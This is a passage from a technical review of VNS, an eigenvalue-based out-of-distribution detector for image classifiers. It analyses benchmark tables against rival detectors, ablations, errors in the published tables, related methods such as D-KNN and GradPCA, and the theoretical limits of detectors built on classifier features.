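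The benchmarks compare VNS with 11 other detectors. Softmax confidence (MSP) and GEN use only the classifier's output probabilities. ASH, SCALE and ADASCALE rescale the network's activations before computing a score from the logits, and IODIN alters the image. The other five use features: nearest neighbours, kernel PCA, NCI, fDBD (which measures how close an input lies to the classifier's decision boundaries) and relative Mahalanobis++ (RMDS++).

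VNS is tuned on noise images. OpenOOD's own search for settings, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses validation samples from real OOD data, so VNS gets less help from tuning than the methods behind many published OpenOOD results did.

The table shows VNS and its closest rivals, in percent. The near and far columns average the AUROC over the datasets in each group.

| Dataset | Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
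|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VNS | 91.2 | 94.1 | 93.13 | 26.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 90.6 | 93.2 | 92.30 | 27.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 92.19 | 27.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | VNS | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.29 | 52.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.66 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | RMDS++ | 80.4 | 82.2 | 81.62 | 53.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | NCI | 80.9 | 81.9 | 81.56 | 52.23 |
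| ImageNet-1K | VNS | 80.7 | 93.7 | 88.51 | 38.99 |
| ImageNet-1K | RMDS++ | 79.3 | 91.8 | 86.83 | 45.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | ADASCALE | 77.1 | 91.5 | 85.74 | 46.59 |

### Small leads on CIFAR

On CIFAR-10, VNS has the best average on both measures, but nearest neighbours accept slightly fewer near-OOD images (an FPR95 of 34.0%, against 34.9%). On CIFAR-100, VNS comes first mostly because none of its results are poor. NCI has the lowest average FPR95 there, and kernel PCA does better than VNS on far-OOD images, with an AUROC of 84.1%, but reaches only 73.5% on near-OOD images. GEN, which does not use the features, nearly ties with VNS on near-OOD images.

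The tables give no spread over the three ResNet-18 networks, so it's hard to say whether leads of this size would survive retraining.

VNS beats RMDS++ by 1.7 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10, which is still the paper's best evidence for the diversity gain itself. VNS seems to use only the predicted class on this dataset, so the weights can't add up the probabilities of several runners-up. The remaining weight, $p^\gamma$, even shrinks when the classifier is unsure, which lowers the score of a novel-looking input.

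### ImageNet results depend on the network

Pasarkar and Dieng report a 13% reduction in FPR95 relative to RMDS++ on ImageNet, or 6.1 percentage points. This is an average over three very different cases. Each table cell below gives FPR95 first and AUROC second.

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNS | 41.28 / 87.48 | 39.16 / 88.79 | 36.54 / 89.27 |
| RMDS++ | 41.36 / 88.07 | 43.52 / 87.16 | 50.41 / 85.27 |
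| GEN | 47.65 / 85.33 | 45.00 / 86.17 | 47.49 / 84.60 |
| NCI | 54.65 / 82.72 | 50.39 / 83.85 | 38.92 / 88.38 |
| SCALE | 89.59 / 68.58 | 85.42 / 71.08 | 33.82 / 90.46 |
| ADASCALE | 56.56 / 82.49 | 54.76 / 82.61 | 28.45 / 92.12 |

VNS has a lower FPR95 than RMDS++ by 0.08 points on ViT-B/16, 4.4 on Swin-T and 13.9 on ResNet-50. About three quarters of the average lead therefore comes from ResNet-50, where RMDS++ is a weak baseline. On that network, NCI is only 2.4 points behind VNS, and SCALE and ADASCALE are both ahead of VNS. On ViT-B/16, RMDS++ has a higher AUROC than VNS.

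Using ADASCALE on the ResNet and RMDS++ on the transformers would give an average FPR95 of 37.8%, slightly better than 39.0% for VNS. But VNS does reasonably well on all three networks with a single method. SCALE, by contrast, accepts 34% of the novel images on ResNet-50 and 90% on ViT-B/16.

Using RMDS++ as the Mahalanobis baseline also helps VNS on ResNet-50. In Müller and Hein's tests on a ResNet-50, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on scaled features had an FPR95 that was 18 points lower than the relative version's. Pasarkar and Dieng's tables don't include the ordinary version.

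Near-OOD detection remains poor for every method. VNS accepts 76% of SSB-Hard images on average. On ResNet-50 it accepts 74.55%, nearly the same as plain softmax confidence (74.48%). Its advantage on that network comes almost entirely from far-OOD datasets such as iNaturalist, where it accepts only 6.9% of images. On Swin-T, its advantage over RMDS++ is instead on near-OOD images, where it leads by 3.9 points, while their far-OOD AUROCs are nearly equal (92.4% for VNS and 92.3% for RMDS++).

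NINCO deserves extra weight because it excludes images that show a known class, whereas most of the other OpenOOD sets for ImageNet contain some, as Müller and Hein point out. VNS and RMDS++ are effectively tied on NINCO, with average AUROCs of 86.16% and 86.09%. RMDS++ has the lower FPR95 on two of the three networks, but on the third, Swin-T, VNS's FPR95 is 9 points lower.

### What the probability weights contribute

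VNS combines features with the classifier's uncertainty, while most competing methods use only one of the two. Pasarkar and Dieng therefore also tested RMDS++ with the same probability weights, and an unweighted VNS that uses only the smallest class gain. Together, these results allow a much fairer comparison. The figures are average AUROCs on the ImageNet tests.

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ResNet-50 | Average |
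|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN (probabilities only) | 85.33 | 86.17 | 84.60 | 85.37 |
| VNS without weights | 87.28 | 87.30 | 84.98 | 86.52 |
| RMDS++ without weights | 88.07 | 87.16 | 85.27 | 86.83 |
| RMDS++ with the VNS weights | 88.35 | 88.54 | 88.10 | 88.33 |
| VNS | 87.48 | 88.79 | 89.26 | 88.51 |

VNS is 0.3 points behind RMDS++ without weights and 0.2 points ahead with weights. Adding the weights to RMDS++ closes about nine tenths of VNS's headline lead, so the weighting explains most of that lead, and on ImageNet the diversity gain is roughly as good as a Mahalanobis distance. Unfortunately, the paper gives no FPR95 for weighted RMDS++, and VNS's largest advantages were in FPR95.

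The weights don't help on every benchmark. They slightly lower the AUROC of RMDS++ on CIFAR-10 (to 91.21%) and CIFAR-100 (to 81.55%). The product of the kernel PCA and GEN scores has the best result on CIFAR-100, at 82.80%.

One of the two missing controls is the weighted sum with every class gain set to the same constant, which would show how well the uncertainty in the weights performs on its own. GEN is a decent stand-in because its formula is almost the same. Comparing against it suggests that the feature comparison adds 2 to 5 points, so the weights alone probably can't explain the result either.

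When the exponent $\gamma$ is 1, the sum of the weights carries almost no information about uncertainty, and the average AUROC is 87.1%, only 0.5 points above the version without weights. The other 1.5 points of the gain appear when $\gamma$ falls below 1, which both brings in the classifier's uncertainty and gives the runner-up classes more influence. A constant-gain control would help to separate these two effects.

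The other missing control is a weighted cosine to the class means. It would replace each gain with

$$1 - \frac{\cos^2(h,\mu_c)}{\text{its average over the class}}$$

and keep the same weights. Because the top eigenvector of a class usually lies close to its mean, I would expect almost the same scores. If the results did match, the eigenvalues would be a way of deriving the detector and nothing in its performance would depend on them.

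### Sensitivity to the settings

In the remaining ablations, Pasarkar and Dieng fix one setting and let the noise images choose the others.

| Setting | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on noise images | 87.48 | 88.79 | 89.26 |
| γ = 1 | 86.75 | 86.98 | 87.45 |
| γ = 0.5 | 87.01 | 88.79 | 88.59 |
| γ = 0.1 | 87.48 | 87.53 | 89.26 |
| K = 10 | 87.48 | 88.94 | 88.38 |
| K = 100 | 86.72 | 87.94 | 89.26 |
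| K = 1,000 | 87.47 | 88.56 | 88.25 |
| g = 0 (no whole-dataset term) | 87.48 | 86.73 | 89.25 |
| g = 1 | 87.45 | 88.79 | 89.26 |
| Five eigenvalues per class | 87.54 | 88.86 | 89.29 |
| Fifty eigenvalues per class | 87.59 | 88.89 | 89.28 |

The search worked well here, even though it used pixel noise, which looks like a poor substitute for real novel images. Among the variants of $\gamma$, $K$ and $g$ in the table, it found the best one for two networks and missed by 0.15 points on the third. Judging by the matching entries, it chose $K = 100$ for ResNet-50 and $K = 10$ for ViT-B/16, and using either value on the other network lowers performance by nearly a point. Copying settings from one model to another is therefore a bad idea, though no single choice is disastrous.

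Using all 1,000 classes, including the many with tiny probabilities, lowers performance by at most about a point. However, the search can still pick a larger $\gamma$ in that case, so the drop could be larger with $K = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

In the paper's table, keeping 5, 10 or 50 eigenvalues gives slightly higher AUROCs on all three networks than keeping only the top one. This contradicts the paper's claim that the top eigenvalue alone gives the strongest results, but the improvements are too small to justify the extra storage.

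### Speed and the test with 1% of the data

On one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, scoring an image with VNS took 0.78 milliseconds on ResNet-50, 1.48 on Swin-T and 2.39 on ViT-B/16, including the time to run the network. These times are 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds longer than those for GEN or NCI. ADASCALE took three to four times as long as VNS because it needs gradients and extra passes through the network.

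VNS was 13 times faster than RMDS++ on Swin-T and 6 times faster on ViT-B/16, which is less than the orders of magnitude that Pasarkar and Dieng describe. It was 80 times faster on ResNet-50, but probably because of a slow implementation of RMDS++.

More strikingly, VNS performed about as well with a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, or about 13 per class, as with all of them. Its average AUROC was 88.96% with the sample and 88.59% with the full set. The difference is smaller than the stated uncertainties of about 0.7 points, roughly the spread between the three networks, so it isn't evidence that using fewer images helps.

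A rough calculation shows why 13 images can be enough. Suppose the class mean accounts for 70% of the energy and individual variation for 30%. The average of 13 images then has a squared error of $0.3/13 \approx 0.023$, compared with a squared length of 0.7 for the true mean, so it is about 10 degrees off. With 1,300 images it is about 1 degree off. If the 10-degree error is spread over many of the 2,048 feature directions, it is nearly orthogonal to any particular new input, so it lowers most alignments by about the same 3% and barely changes their order.

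The same argument applies to any detector that stores one direction per class, such as one that uses cosine similarity to the class mean. Pasarkar and Dieng report this test only for VNS, so it doesn't show that VNS is better than those detectors. The classifier had also been trained on all of ImageNet, and its probabilities don't depend on the size of the reference set. In practice, this helps someone who has a trained network but can get only a small part of its training data.

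### Errors in the published tables

Several entries in the VNS tables are inconsistent with their neighbours.

| Entry | Printed | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|
| RMDS++ FPR95, CIFAR-100 against MNIST | 79.37 | About 52.9, from the row's average |
| VNS average AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 82.29 | 82.24, from the row's six entries |
| Kernel PCA average FPR95, ResNet-50 | 73.57 | 71.10, from the row's five entries |
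| Nearest-neighbour results, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 | Identical rows | Unknown for one of the networks |

The first printed value repeats the AUROC from the same test, and the third repeats the Swin-T average, so both look like copying mistakes. None of the first three values affects which detector ranks highest.

The duplicated nearest-neighbour rows are more serious because the average over the three networks counts the same row twice. The ViT-B/16 row is probably the wrong one. Its FPR95 on textures is 21%, and the other feature-based detectors (NCI, kernel PCA and fDBD) get 18% to 29% on ResNet-50 but 45% to 49% on ViT-B/16. If the ViT-B/16 row is wrong, nearest neighbours would need an FPR95 of about 11% on that network to match VNS's average. No detector in the paper comes close to that, so VNS should still lead nearest neighbours, though by an unknown margin.

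### Would the ranking hold on other networks?

Three ImageNet networks are a small sample, and two networks with the same architecture can give very different results. Müller and Hein used the same five OOD datasets as Pasarkar and Dieng to test a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy. Their FPR95 was 70.4% for RMDS++, compared with 50.4% in the VNS paper, and 80.3% for a version of ASH, compared with 37.0%. The difference in trained weights was enough to turn ASH from one of the better detectors into one of the worst.

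*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the network or the detector by itself. Without the near-OOD tests, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

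SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but it performed almost at its best with the original training recipe and much worse with some others. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that such detectors are over-specialised to the networks researchers usually develop them on. fDBD and GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, lost only about 2 points on average when the recipe changed. SCALE's win over VNS on ResNet-50 may therefore not hold with other training recipes, but nobody has shown that VNS is any more stable.

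Krumpl and colleagues tested how well detectors distinguish novel images from known images that the network classified correctly, and from known images that it misclassified. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 90.7% for the correctly classified images but 67.7% for the misclassified ones, while that of nearest neighbours fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%. A detector that relies on confidence flags many known images just because they are difficult. VNS should have the same problem to some extent, because its weights grow when the classifier is unsure.

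Higher classification accuracy does not guarantee better detection. Among networks less accurate than the original recipe, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08).

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 detectors on smaller images, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two similar datasets. On a convolutional network, scores based on the logits were strongest for near-OOD images. For more distant images, the strongest scores included fDBD and CTM, which measures the cosine between an input and the class means. In a further test on ResNet-18 networks, CTM was the best single detector to choose in advance. CTM is nearly VNS without the weights, so the missing cosine control could well be a strong competitor.

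On transformers, by contrast, reconstruction errors were among the best detectors at every distance. Kernel PCA, one of the weakest detectors in the ImageNet tests of VNS, did especially well at intermediate distances. The same study also tested whether the geometry of a network's features could predict which detectors would work well, without any OOD data. This method worked when transferred from one convolutional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet models its shortlists of detectors were about as good as random ones of the same size.

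Pretraining also matters. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested 12 transformers on the same five ImageNet OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ and its relative version, RMDS++, had almost the same average FPR95, 36.0% and 36.1%, so using RMDS++ as a baseline is less of a problem for these transformers than for ResNet-50. But the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ ranged from 27% to 45% across the models.

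Janiak and colleagues also question whether features should always have length 1, as they do in VNS. For one ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 35.7% on the original features and 38.7% on those scaled to length 1. They suggest dividing each vector by a power of its length and choosing the power from known data alone, which lowered the average FPR95 to 35.3%. VNS could do the same, but its feature vectors would then vary in length and the trace of $\rho$ would no longer be 1.

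The most recent large comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), uses 655 ImageNet validation images that have an ImageNet label but show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. It tested 21 detectors on eight networks. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was best on six of the eight, but even the best detector for each network accepted 64% to 80% of the novel images. Changing the network mattered more than switching from the second-best detector to the best, which gained 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3, the strongest network.

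Rozumnyi and colleagues included a plain cosine to the class means and a version scaled with softmax, which comes close to the missing control. None of the four studies included VNS, so the only evidence for its accuracy is still Pasarkar and Dieng's.

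## What can a single leading direction not see?

A detector that keeps one eigenvector per class measures how well an input aligns with that direction, but not where the rest of the input's energy lies. It can therefore reject a known input that belongs to a less common variety of its class. It can also accept a novel input whose unusual features lie in directions where known inputs rarely have much energy.

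### A class with two kinds of member

Suppose a "piano" class contains photographs of whole instruments (60%) and close-ups of keys (40%). In the simplest case, all vectors of one kind are identical and the two kinds are at right angles. Then $\rho = \mathrm{diag}(0.6, 0.4)$, and the top eigenvector $u$ points along the whole-instrument vectors. A new close-up has alignment $\alpha = 0$ with $u$, so its top-eigenvalue gain is $1 - 0/0.6 = 1$, the highest possible, even though its vector is identical to those of 40% of the class.

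The exact order-2 gain is $2 - 0.8/0.52 \approx 0.46$, because $h^\top\rho\,h = 0.4$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2) = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$. The table compares the close-up with an input at right angles to both kinds.

| Input | Top-eigenvalue gain (maximum 1) | Rank-one order-2 gain (maximum 2) | Exact order-2 gain (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instrument | −0.67 | −1.33 | −0.31 |
| Close-up of keys | 1 | 2 | 0.46 |
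| Unlike either | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If this were the only class, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images would have to accept the close-ups. With either of the first two scores, it would also accept every novel input, giving an FPR95 of 100%. With the exact order-2 gain, the threshold would be 0.46 and the detector would reject the unfamiliar input. In a detector with 1,000 classes, one such class hardly moves the shared threshold, so the detector is more likely to wrongly flag the close-ups.

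The largest eigenvalue doesn't contain the information needed here. Estimation error from nearly tied eigenvalues isn't the problem, because with 1,300 images the first direction leads by 260 items. The exact order-2 gain does contain the information, but it protects rarer kinds less. If close-ups made up 10% of the class, their gain would be 1.76.

Real features are less extreme, especially in networks like ResNet-50 whose features are never negative. Two non-negative vectors are at right angles only if every feature that is active in one is exactly zero in the other. ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions in the image, so exact zeros should be uncommon. Even unrelated vectors would then have a cosine well above zero. For example, two long vectors with entries drawn independently from an exponential distribution have a cosine of about 0.5, compared with about 0 for entries drawn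 from a normal distribution centred on zero.

The next table repeats the 60/40 example with different cosines between the two kinds.

| Cosine between the kinds | λ | λ / second eigenvalue | Top-eigenvalue gain of the smaller kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.06 |

Pasarkar and Dieng found an average ratio of about ten, which roughly matches the last row. It also held on two transformers, so non-negative features can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the classifier has to give both kinds of piano a high logit for the same class, which pushes their vectors towards a common direction. Because the ratio is an average over 1,000 classes, a few classes could still have vectors that point in very different directions.

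### Small deviations in rarely used directions

Scaling features to length 1 gives a one-direction score some sensitivity to all the others. Take an input with average alignment, $\alpha = \lambda$, and add a component of length $r$ at right angles to it and to $u$. Without scaling, the squared component along $u$ would not change, so the score would not change either. With scaling, the alignment falls to $\lambda/(1+r^2)$ and the gain rises from 0 to

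$$\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

An added component as long as the original vector raises the gain to 0.5, but one 0.3 times as long raises it only to 0.08. In a class with $\lambda = 0.7$, an ordinary image with an alignment of 0.6 has a gain of 0.14. It therefore counts as more novel than an image with the shorter added component, even if only the latter deviates in a direction absent from all known images.

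Some evidence suggests that novel inputs deviate more in the rarely used directions. *MaRS* (2026) measures residual vectors along each principal direction for one known and one novel set of medical microscopy images. Fewer than a third of the directions held more than 90% of the known variance. Relative to the known images, the novel ones deviated 1.64 times as much in the remaining directions as in these main ones. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits the features by how much they influence the classifier's output. The least influential part separated far-OOD images from known ones better than the full features did.

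The direction of the residual also carries information about the class. *CORE* (2026) computes the average residual direction for each class and measures the cosine between that direction and a test image's residual. The cosine was higher for known images than for novel ones on all five networks, by 0.27 and 0.33 on two transformers and by 0.05 to 0.09 on convolutional networks. A score that uses only $\alpha$ discards this information, and probably loses more of it on transformers.

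A residual may also add more information to a classifier's confidence than the leading direction does. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied the related task of recognising a classifier's mistakes on known classes. On a ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole dataset improved the AUROC of residual scores by 5.6 points, but only about 0.2 points of that gain remained after they combined the scores with softmax confidence. They conclude that confidence already contains most of the information in the features about how well the classes separate.

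Their detector therefore removes the 512 main directions and measures the distance to the 100th nearest neighbour within the predicted class. Combined with confidence, it matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, though the improvement was often small. This is a concern for VNS because the top eigenvector of a class lies close to the class mean, a direction the classifier also relies on. But recognising mistakes differs from recognising new classes, and VNS's lead over GEN on ImageNet suggests that its class gains aren't entirely redundant.

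### D-KNN: a separate distance for the residual

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) tries to explain why distance-based detectors sometimes miss images that seem easy to detect, such as handwritten digits or pictures full of sensor noise. It attributes these misses to neural collapse, which concentrates the features' energy in a principal subspace spanned by the class means. On a WideResNet, the principal subspace had 28 times as much energy as the residual subspace for CIFAR-10 and 490 times as much for CIFAR-100. If a digit lands near a known class in the principal subspace, its deviation in the residual subspace may be too small to affect the total distance.

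For example, suppose the squared distance from a known image to its neighbour has mean $0.25$ and standard deviation $0.05$ in the principal part, and mean $0.01$ and standard deviation $0.002$ in the residual part. A digit with squared distances of $0.25$ and $0.03$ is 10 standard deviations from the mean in the residual part but only 0.4 in the total, so the total alone does not reveal it. The gain $1 - \alpha/\lambda$ can miss it for the same reason.

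Their method, D-KNN, measures the two parts separately:

1. Scale the features to length 1, subtract their mean, and use principal component analysis to split each vector into a principal and a residual part.
2. Add the mean back to each part and scale the result to length 1 again.
3. In each part, measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector.
4. Subtract the average distance for known data, divide by its standard deviation, and average the two results with equal weights.

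The fourth step matters most because it gives a small but very unusual residual as much weight as a large distance in the principal part.

The explanation is plausible, but neural collapse is a poor account of it. If collapse were complete, every known vector would coincide with its class mean, and the distances between known neighbours would be zero. Even a tiny residual would then stand out in an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. What hides the residual is the remaining variation among neighbours in the principal part, and the 490-fold ratio doesn't measure that, because it includes the distances between classes. (It also can't describe the split D-KNN uses on CIFAR-100, which keeps 95% of the variance and so has a ratio of about 19.)

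Peng and colleagues also prove that the error rate of their calibrated score tends to zero under ideal collapse. They assume that the average scores of known and novel inputs stay a fixed distance apart while the spread of the known scores shrinks to zero. Any score with those two properties, including the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance, would separate known from novel inputs, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer D-KNN.

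The table shows FPR95 in percent. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, an older score that uses no distances.

| Test | Nearest neighbours | D-KNN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against MNIST digits, WideResNet | 31.3 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| The same, DenseNet-101 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 62.9 |
| The same, ResNet-18 | 83.5 | 54.9 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-100 against its own images with Gaussian noise | 31.5 | 24.0 | 81.9 |
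| ImageNet, ResNet-50, average of seven OOD sets | 57.1 | 54.6 | 64.1 |
| – iNaturalist | 62.6 | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| – Textures | 11.9 | 15.9 | 53.1 |
| – ImageNet-O | 64.9 | 74.5 | 100.0 |

The first row shows the main result, a large improvement over nearest neighbours. On the same test, however, Energy makes almost no errors, and even plain softmax confidence accepts only 2.8% of the digits, so on this network the digits were a problem for distance methods but not for detectors in general. On DenseNet-101, nearest neighbours had no such problem, and D-KNN made the result slightly worse. Over all seven OOD sets for CIFAR-100, D-KNN improved on nearest neighbours with each of the three networks, but about 70% of the average improvement on the WideResNet came from two sets of handwritten characters.

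According to the abstract, the AUROC for Gaussian noise rose from 79.7% with softmax confidence to 94.9%. Nearest neighbours already had an AUROC of 93.4%, so the residual part added 1.5 points. It helped more with Gaussian and shot noise than with frost or blur, which fits the explanation. These images still show known classes, though, so they would not count as novel under OpenOOD.

On ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell by only 2.5 points. Peng and colleagues call their result the best average, but their table shows a lower average FPR95 (53.6%) for ReAct, which limits unusually large activations. D-KNN had the highest average AUROC, at 85.2%. The loss on Textures is awkward because they give texture patterns as an example of the simple images that D-KNN should catch. The losses on Textures and ImageNet-O also appeared on a second network with contrastive training, so they are probably not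 specific to one set of weights. Giving the residual equal weight can evidently add noise as well as information.

Peng and colleagues did not test VNS. In Pasarkar and Dieng's own tests on ResNet-18 networks, VNS accepted 50.0% of MNIST digits as CIFAR-100 images. Nearest neighbours accepted 48.6%, and kernel PCA, which scores only the part outside the main directions, accepted 45.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, VNS was the best detector on digits. Adding a residual score might therefore help VNS with simple images on some networks, but it could also make near-OOD detection worse, since kernel PCA did poorly at that on CIFAR-100.

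### Why more eigenvectors barely help at order 2

Storing more eigenvectors looks like an obvious remedy. If VNS keeps $r$ of them, the class gain for large $N$ is

$$2 - 2\,\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i\alpha_i}{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i^2}.$$

This would fix the piano class, because the second eigenvector lowers the close-up's gain from 2 to 0.46. But it helps very little with rarely used directions, because the formula multiplies the energy $\alpha_i$ in each direction by that direction's eigenvalue. The table gives the weights relative to the first direction, with leverage for comparison.

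| Eigenvalue of the direction | Order-2 weight (energy there lowers the score) | Leverage weight (energy there raises the score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 700 |
| 0 | 0 | Unlimited without a ridge |

An extra eigenvector lets an order-2 score count some off-axis energy as familiar, but it doesn't help the score flag energy in a new direction, which has zero weight whether or not the detector stores that direction. Suppose a class has eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.07. If 10% of an input's energy moves from the second direction to one where no known image has energy, the gain rises by 0.03. Moving the same amount from the first direction to the second raises the gain by about 0.25, even though the second direction is familiar.

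This explains why keeping up to 50 eigenvalues hardly changed the results on ImageNet. The second eigenvector would have helped with classes like the piano example, so the results suggest that such classes are uncommon in ImageNet. A score needs weights like those of leverage to use the rare directions.

### What GradPCA proves

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) ask in *GradPCA* when the spectrum of known data can prove that an input is novel. They call an input OOD if it lies outside the support of the known distribution, the region where that distribution has positive density. They use the spectrum of $S = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, the second-moment matrix over the whole known distribution, where $h$ can be any feature map with finite average squared norm.

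By their first theorem, an input $x$ is certainly OOD if $h$ is continuous at $x$ and $h(x)$ has a nonzero component outside the range of $S$. Let $v$ be that component. It lies in a direction with eigenvalue zero, so $v^\top S v = 0$, which means the known inputs have no energy along $v$. If $x$ were in the support, inputs very close to it would occur with positive probability, and by continuity they would also have energy along $v$, which contradicts $v^\top S v = 0$.

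An input with a component outside the range of $S$ is guaranteed to be novel, but an input inside the range may be known or novel. If $S$ has full rank, no input has a component outside its range, so a detector that measures only this component can't detect any novel inputs. Seleznova and colleagues prove that such a detector can work only if the known features span fewer dimensions than the features of all possible inputs. VNS and leverage don't need this condition because they also use the relative sizes of the non-zero eigenvalues, but they have no comparable guarantee.

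In practice, $S$ must be estimated. Suppose the true matrix has rank $C$, its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is $\lambda_C$, and the estimate differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction. Let $s$ be the share of the input's squared length that lies within the top $C$ estimated eigenvectors. The input is certainly OOD if

$$s < 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_C - \varepsilon}.$$

With $\lambda_C = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the condition certifies an input only if more than 22% of its energy is outside the subspace. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the condition can't certify any input. Keeping $\varepsilon$ below that limit is hard for ImageNet. If unit-length features had rank 1,000, one dimension for each class, the smallest eigenvalue could be at most 0.001, so $\varepsilon$ would have to stay below about 0.0003. Real features also vary around their class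 means, so their true rank is higher than the number of classes.

The theorems don't establish that novel inputs leave the known subspace, and Seleznova and colleagues say this is unclear for hidden activations. Attackers can construct inputs that imitate known features. Supervised training reduces the effective rank of the features, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that this effect is stronger when all the training data come from a single domain. A lower rank leaves more directions outside the known subspace, but this helps detection only if novel inputs have components in those directions.

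Seleznova and colleagues therefore replace the features with gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to a small change in each parameter. Their method, GradPCA, computes the average gradient for each class, finds the principal directions of these averages, and scores an input by the share of its gradient's length that lies along those directions. They expect novel inputs to stand out more in this much larger space. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC over six benchmarks, but on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained ResNet, kernel PCA on ordinary features had a lower FPR95 (23.1% versus 27.9%).

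The default version may not use much of the larger space. The paper's appendix describes the chosen parameters as those of the classifier. If this means the final linear layer, the gradient of a logit with respect to its class's weights is the feature vector $h$. Using the largest logit places $h$ in the predicted class's position, and averaging the logits repeats it for every class. In both cases, the gradient contains only $h$ and possibly the predicted class, so an input that matches a known feature vector and its label would also match the gradient.

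## Which novel inputs escape every score built on classifier features?

If a novel image produces the same feature vector $h$ as an ordinary cat, every score computed from $h$ is the same for both images. This applies to eigenvalue gains, leverage, distances and logits, which are all functions of $h$. Li and colleagues argue that such cases follow from how classifiers learn, so a better scoring rule can't remove them.

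### The argument, premise by premise

1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its known classes. It gives the network no reason to learn other features, even ones that would distinguish the known classes from everything else.
2. An unseen class may therefore share its learned features with a known class.
3. A feature score measures whether $h$ is unusual for known data. Whether the input comes from a different source is a separate question. A novel input can have ordinary features, and a rare variety of a known class can have unusual ones.

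Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached about 95% accuracy, but telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. With dogs as the novel class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. If the network gives a dog features typical of a cat, the dog's alignment with the cat class's top eigenvector and its leverage are also typical, so neither an eigenvalue score nor a volume score would flag it.

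The second step shows that novel inputs can share the features of known ones, but not how often they do. A network can keep features it doesn't strictly need, and separating 1,000 classes takes many more features than separating three, so the frequency has to be measured.

### How much error do the features force?

The overlap between the two feature distributions sets an exact limit. Let $o$ be the share of probability that the known and novel distributions of $h$ have in common. At any threshold, the share of novel inputs caught can exceed the share of known inputs wrongly flagged by at most $1-o$. Integrating over all thresholds gives

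$$\text{AUROC} \leq 1 - \frac{o^2}{2}.$$

With complete overlap, no score beats 50%. With an overlap of 30%, the limit is 95.5%.

Since nobody knows these distributions exactly, Li and colleagues used an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and novel images. They tested it on held-out images with four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two ViTs. Even the oracle made errors, notably on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images from classes outside the 1,000 known ones. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any feature-based method.

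A linear oracle shows only what is achievable, so that claim is too strong. Suppose the known vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, equally common, and the novel ones are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Every linear score then has an AUROC of 50%, but the squared cosine with $(1,0)$ separates the two groups perfectly. In practice, though, when Li and colleagues compared the oracle with six existing detectors on a range of networks, the best of the six consistently did worse.

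### The useful directions depend on the novel inputs

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector has to use the right feature directions to find it. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on known and novel features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, on the ViTs, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

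On ViT-S/16, the 32 components that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on textures and on the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist. A detector that has only known data to work from can't reliably choose which components to use.

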